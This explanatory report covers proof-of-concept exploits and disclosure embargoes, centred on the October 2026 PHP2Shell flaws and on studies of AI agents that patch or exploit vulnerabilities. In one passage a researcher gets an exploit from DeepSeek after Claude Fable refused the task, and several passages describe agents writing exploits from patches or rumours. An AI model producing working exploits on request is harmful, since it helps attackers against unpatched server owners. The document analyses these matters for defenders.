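The exploit code that attackers' agents download also helps people repair and protect software. In Le and colleagues' repair experiment, 95.2% of Go patches stopped the exploit when the agent had a readable proof of concept showing how a function went wrong, compared with 69.4% without it. For C and C++, the proof of concept was an opaque data file and made no difference.

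### Stopping an exploit and fixing a flaw

The agent received the same PoC that was used to score its patch. It could keep changing the patch until the exploit failed, so some of the gain may not reflect a better understanding of the flaw. The PoCs were also cleaner than many public ones. For 37 of the 62 Go bugs, Le and colleagues found no published PoC and wrote their own.

A patch can stop an exploit and still be wrong. Because of a bug, a PHP function that lists the values between two limits crashed when one limit was itself a list. The developers corrected how the function recognised its inputs. A cruder patch would reject any unusual combination of inputs, including a number paired with a numeral stored as text, which PHP is meant to accept. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the cruder one breaks a feature websites may rely on.

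To catch such mistakes, the researchers also ran the tests that the developers had added with their own fix. The readable PoC helped much less by this measure. With it, 30 of 62 Go patches passed, compared with 26 without it, a difference that could be chance because each condition was run only once. For C and C++, nine of 25 patches passed either way.

Newer models narrowed the gap but did not close it. The patches Claude Opus 4.7 wrote without a PoC stopped the exploit for 90.2% of all 112 bugs and passed the developers' tests for 60.7%. A patch that fails these tests may still fix the vulnerability, since the tests also check that the program behaves as its developers intended.

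### Testing systems and detecting attacks

Owners also use PoCs to find out whether they are exposed. The two PHP flaws patched on 21 October 2026, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, many teams found it hardest to confirm that they were safe after patching. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says that version numbers proved unreliable and that external scans produced both false positives and false negatives. Some servers did not reveal their PHP version, and many administrators had turned off the setting that displays it to hinder attackers.

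Running a PoC against one's own server tests how the server behaves, whatever its version number. The server is vulnerable if the exploit works, but a failure may only mean that the PoC needs adapting. CrossPloit found this while confirming 149 vulnerable releases that the official lists had left out, which shows that defenders can also use exploits to correct those lists.

Running a PoC also produces the traffic and log entries that a detection rule has to recognise. Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) recommends running exploits in a laboratory to see which attacks a company's monitoring misses, then writing rules from the results instead of guessing from an advisory. The Internet Archive did something similar during the PHP emergency, using Claude to write fixes for its older PHP versions and local models to run simulated attacks, according to a message from its founder,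 Brewster Kahle, quoted in thezvi's *The Hackening* (2026). A rule that matches only one PoC can still miss a variation on it.

### The broken PHP embargo

The PHP flaws also set off an argument about what to publish and when. The security companies Calif and Wiz had found the flaws in August, with help from an OpenAI project. Everyone who knew the details was supposed to observe an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing until a set time. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of how it failed, and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* adds what Amazon saw on the decoy servers it uses to study attackers:

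| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoys record an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project warns the public and brings the patches forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally posts a video of its PoC working |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several new exploits |
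| 21 October, 07:41 | The company Chainguard releases software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the patches |

The leak began partly by accident. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, a self-employed consultant who posted the CVE numbers apologises and says his contact had told him there was no embargo.

### The case for publishing less, or later

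In *PHP2Shell*, Fastly, which carries and filters traffic for websites, defends embargoes. It argues that an early fix is a "roadmap" for attackers, because they can compare it with the old version while most other vendors have no patch. A filtering rule can also reveal the flaw, because anyone can send requests to a protected website, see which ones the filter blocks and infer what it is looking for. Attackers can then look for servers that the filter doesn't cover. On this view, a company that acts early protects its own customers but puts everyone else at greater risk.

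Akamai, a company in the same business, makes a narrower point in *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, about the period before a patch exists. It approves of a vendor that confirmed the PHP leak but withheld the technical details until the patch was out, and criticises an independent researcher who published a PoC before then. It leaves open whether researchers should publish a PoC after the patch. iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) describes a researcher who posted two PoCs within hours of the leak, although iTnews could not confirm that they worked.

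### The case for publishing promptly

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, apologised for the stress he had caused the PHP maintainers but defended his decision to release the fix. 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, which relays an interview with Politico, reports that he thought attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws and that this justified the release. Others involved disputed his assessment, and he acknowledged that there is no clear threshold for how much evidence is enough.

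Amazon recorded the first attempts before Lorenc's release, which supports him on the timing. Its records don't show that the attempts would have worked. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could analyse Chainguard's software to find the flaw, but the largest recorded surge in attempts followed the official patches. Cloudflare, which also filters web traffic, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it.

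People who favour immediate disclosure argue that a flaw endangers system owners whether or not they know about it, and that owners who know can protect themselves before a patch is ready. Many did so in October by taking their websites offline. They needed to know that the flaw existed but not how to exploit it, so their experience supports warning owners early more than it supports publishing a PoC early.

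Secrecy can also leave a flaw unfixed for longer. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but were not concerned about it at first.

The main argument for publishing a working exploit is that defenders can use it in the ways described above. Anyday Security adds that many security teams postpone work on a flaw because it has no public PoC. That delay is dangerous if attackers can build their own exploits.

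### When a rumour is enough

An embargo works only if outsiders can't find the flaw from whatever leaks out. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported that outsiders apparently could in one case. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes his account. About ten minutes after OCaml developers shared a patch for discussion, a website began to receive probes for the type of flaw it fixed. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public code repositories.

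Madhavapeddy then tried it himself. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that his agents found the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He used DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable refused the task.

This is one expert's experience with software he knows well. He did not report a run without the hint, so the agents might have found the flaw anyway. Websites also receive automated probes all the time, so the ten-minute interval is suggestive but not conclusive.

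The PHP case is a second example with the same weakness. In the message that thezvi quotes, Lorenc says his team learned on a Friday that something was coming in PHP, and found the flaw that night by asking a leading AI model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". From the hint, the team knew which program to examine and that the search was worth the effort, but almost nothing about the flaw.

Willison concludes that such fast discovery seems incompatible with current embargo practice in open-source software. Schneier, a security expert, agrees that a rumour of a flaw is enough for an agent to find it. OCaml's security team decides whether to embargo a report based partly on how severe the flaw is and how widely people use the software. The team could also reasonably consider how easily an agent could find the flaw from a hint.

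Embargoes can last much longer than ten minutes. According to a notice on Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, a researcher discovered an earlier OCaml flaw on 4 November 2025, and the developers finished the patch on 24 December. The notice appeared in February 2026.

AI-generated reports may lengthen these delays. The maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to online storage, wrote in a Hacker News comment quoted by Willison that his project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. About three-quarters of them needed attention. He said the wait for a CVE number had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks. In June, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* noted that open-source projects had patched only 97 of 1,596 flaws that Anthropic reported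 to them.

According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy proposes that projects develop fixes in private, release updates continuously and use network filters to block attacks until owners install the updates. Fastly's objection applies to the filters, because an attacker can study them.

### ExploitTotal's claim

Anyday Security runs ExploitTotal, a website that lists which patched flaws AI can exploit. In November 2026, the company claimed that GLM-5.3, an openly available model, had produced crashes or working exploits for more than 200 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel when given only the advisory and the patch. The company found no public exploit for 80% of the flaws with working exploits, and it puts the median cost at $25.42.

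These figures come from a vendor and omit much of the information needed to judge them. Anyday Security says it tested "hundreds" of flaws but doesn't give the exact number, or say how many of the 200 successes were working exploits and how many were only crashes, so the 80% is not a success rate. In its main example, a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code, it credits the model with triggering the flaw but "our pipeline" with gaining higher privileges, so the software around the model may have helped gain those privileges.

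No outside researcher appears to have checked the claim. Independent studies make part of it plausible, since Pu and colleagues' agents crashed the Linux kernel using patches, and CVE-GENIE reproduced 231 flaws that had no published PoC. There is less support for the claim that agents can produce working exploits cheaply. The older GLM-5.1 exploited only four of ExploitGym's 898 flaws as intended, even though it was given an input that triggered a crash for each. Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits cost nearly $2,000 each, almost 80 times ExploitTotal's median. Part of that difference could arise because ExploitTotal used cheaper models, targeted easier flaws or left failed runs out of its median.

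ExploitTotal publishes its verdict on each flaw but gives the working PoC only to defenders whose identity it has verified, much as AI developers restrict their specialised security models. If exploits are as easy to reproduce as the company claims, this restriction does little to stop an attacker, who could run the same model on the same patch for about $25. The attacker could also use the free verdicts to choose which flaws are worth the money. The restriction protects more if exploits are harder to reproduce than the company suggests.

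### Withholding a PoC after the patch is out

Once a patch is public, withholding a PoC can at most delay attackers who can write their own exploit. The delay helps if owners install the patch in the meantime. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 servers have the patch after one day, 230 after a day and a half, and 600 after a week. A working exploit published after one day would expose 800 servers. Withholding it protects 400 of them if attackers would otherwise need until the end of the week to write their own, but only 30 if they would need just 12 more hours.

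Withholding an exploit delays attackers less when they have stronger models. Mythos Preview built eight Firefox exploits from patches in about 12 hours, so withholding exploits for those flaws would have gained little time against an attacker with that model. For the ten flaws the model failed to exploit, a published exploit could still have made a large difference.

How much withholding a PoC hinders a weaker model depends on the kind of PoC. A model that can't turn a crash into an exploit gains little from a crashing input, as GLM-5.1's results suggest. It may still be able to run a finished exploit, so withholding the exploit could prevent the attack. Models of moderate ability gain more from a PoC that needs further work, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's CrossPloit results suggest.

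Delaying publication of exploit details helps less when owners can't or don't update. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, while an analysis quoted by thezvi found 46.1% among large sites that reveal their version. The PHP project issued fixes for some of these versions, but owners of servers running the others could have used the extra time only to upgrade or disconnect them. During the delay, defenders without a proof-of-concept exploit would have had more trouble testing those servers.

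The aftermath of the PHP patches suggests that a reliable exploit can remain valuable for weeks. Researcher Yotam Perkal says in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) that most public proof-of-concept exploits did not work reliably on real systems, partly because PHP servers place code at random locations in memory. About three weeks after the patches, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Prompt patching and undetected attacks may explain part of that gap, but attackers could study the patches throughout those weeks.
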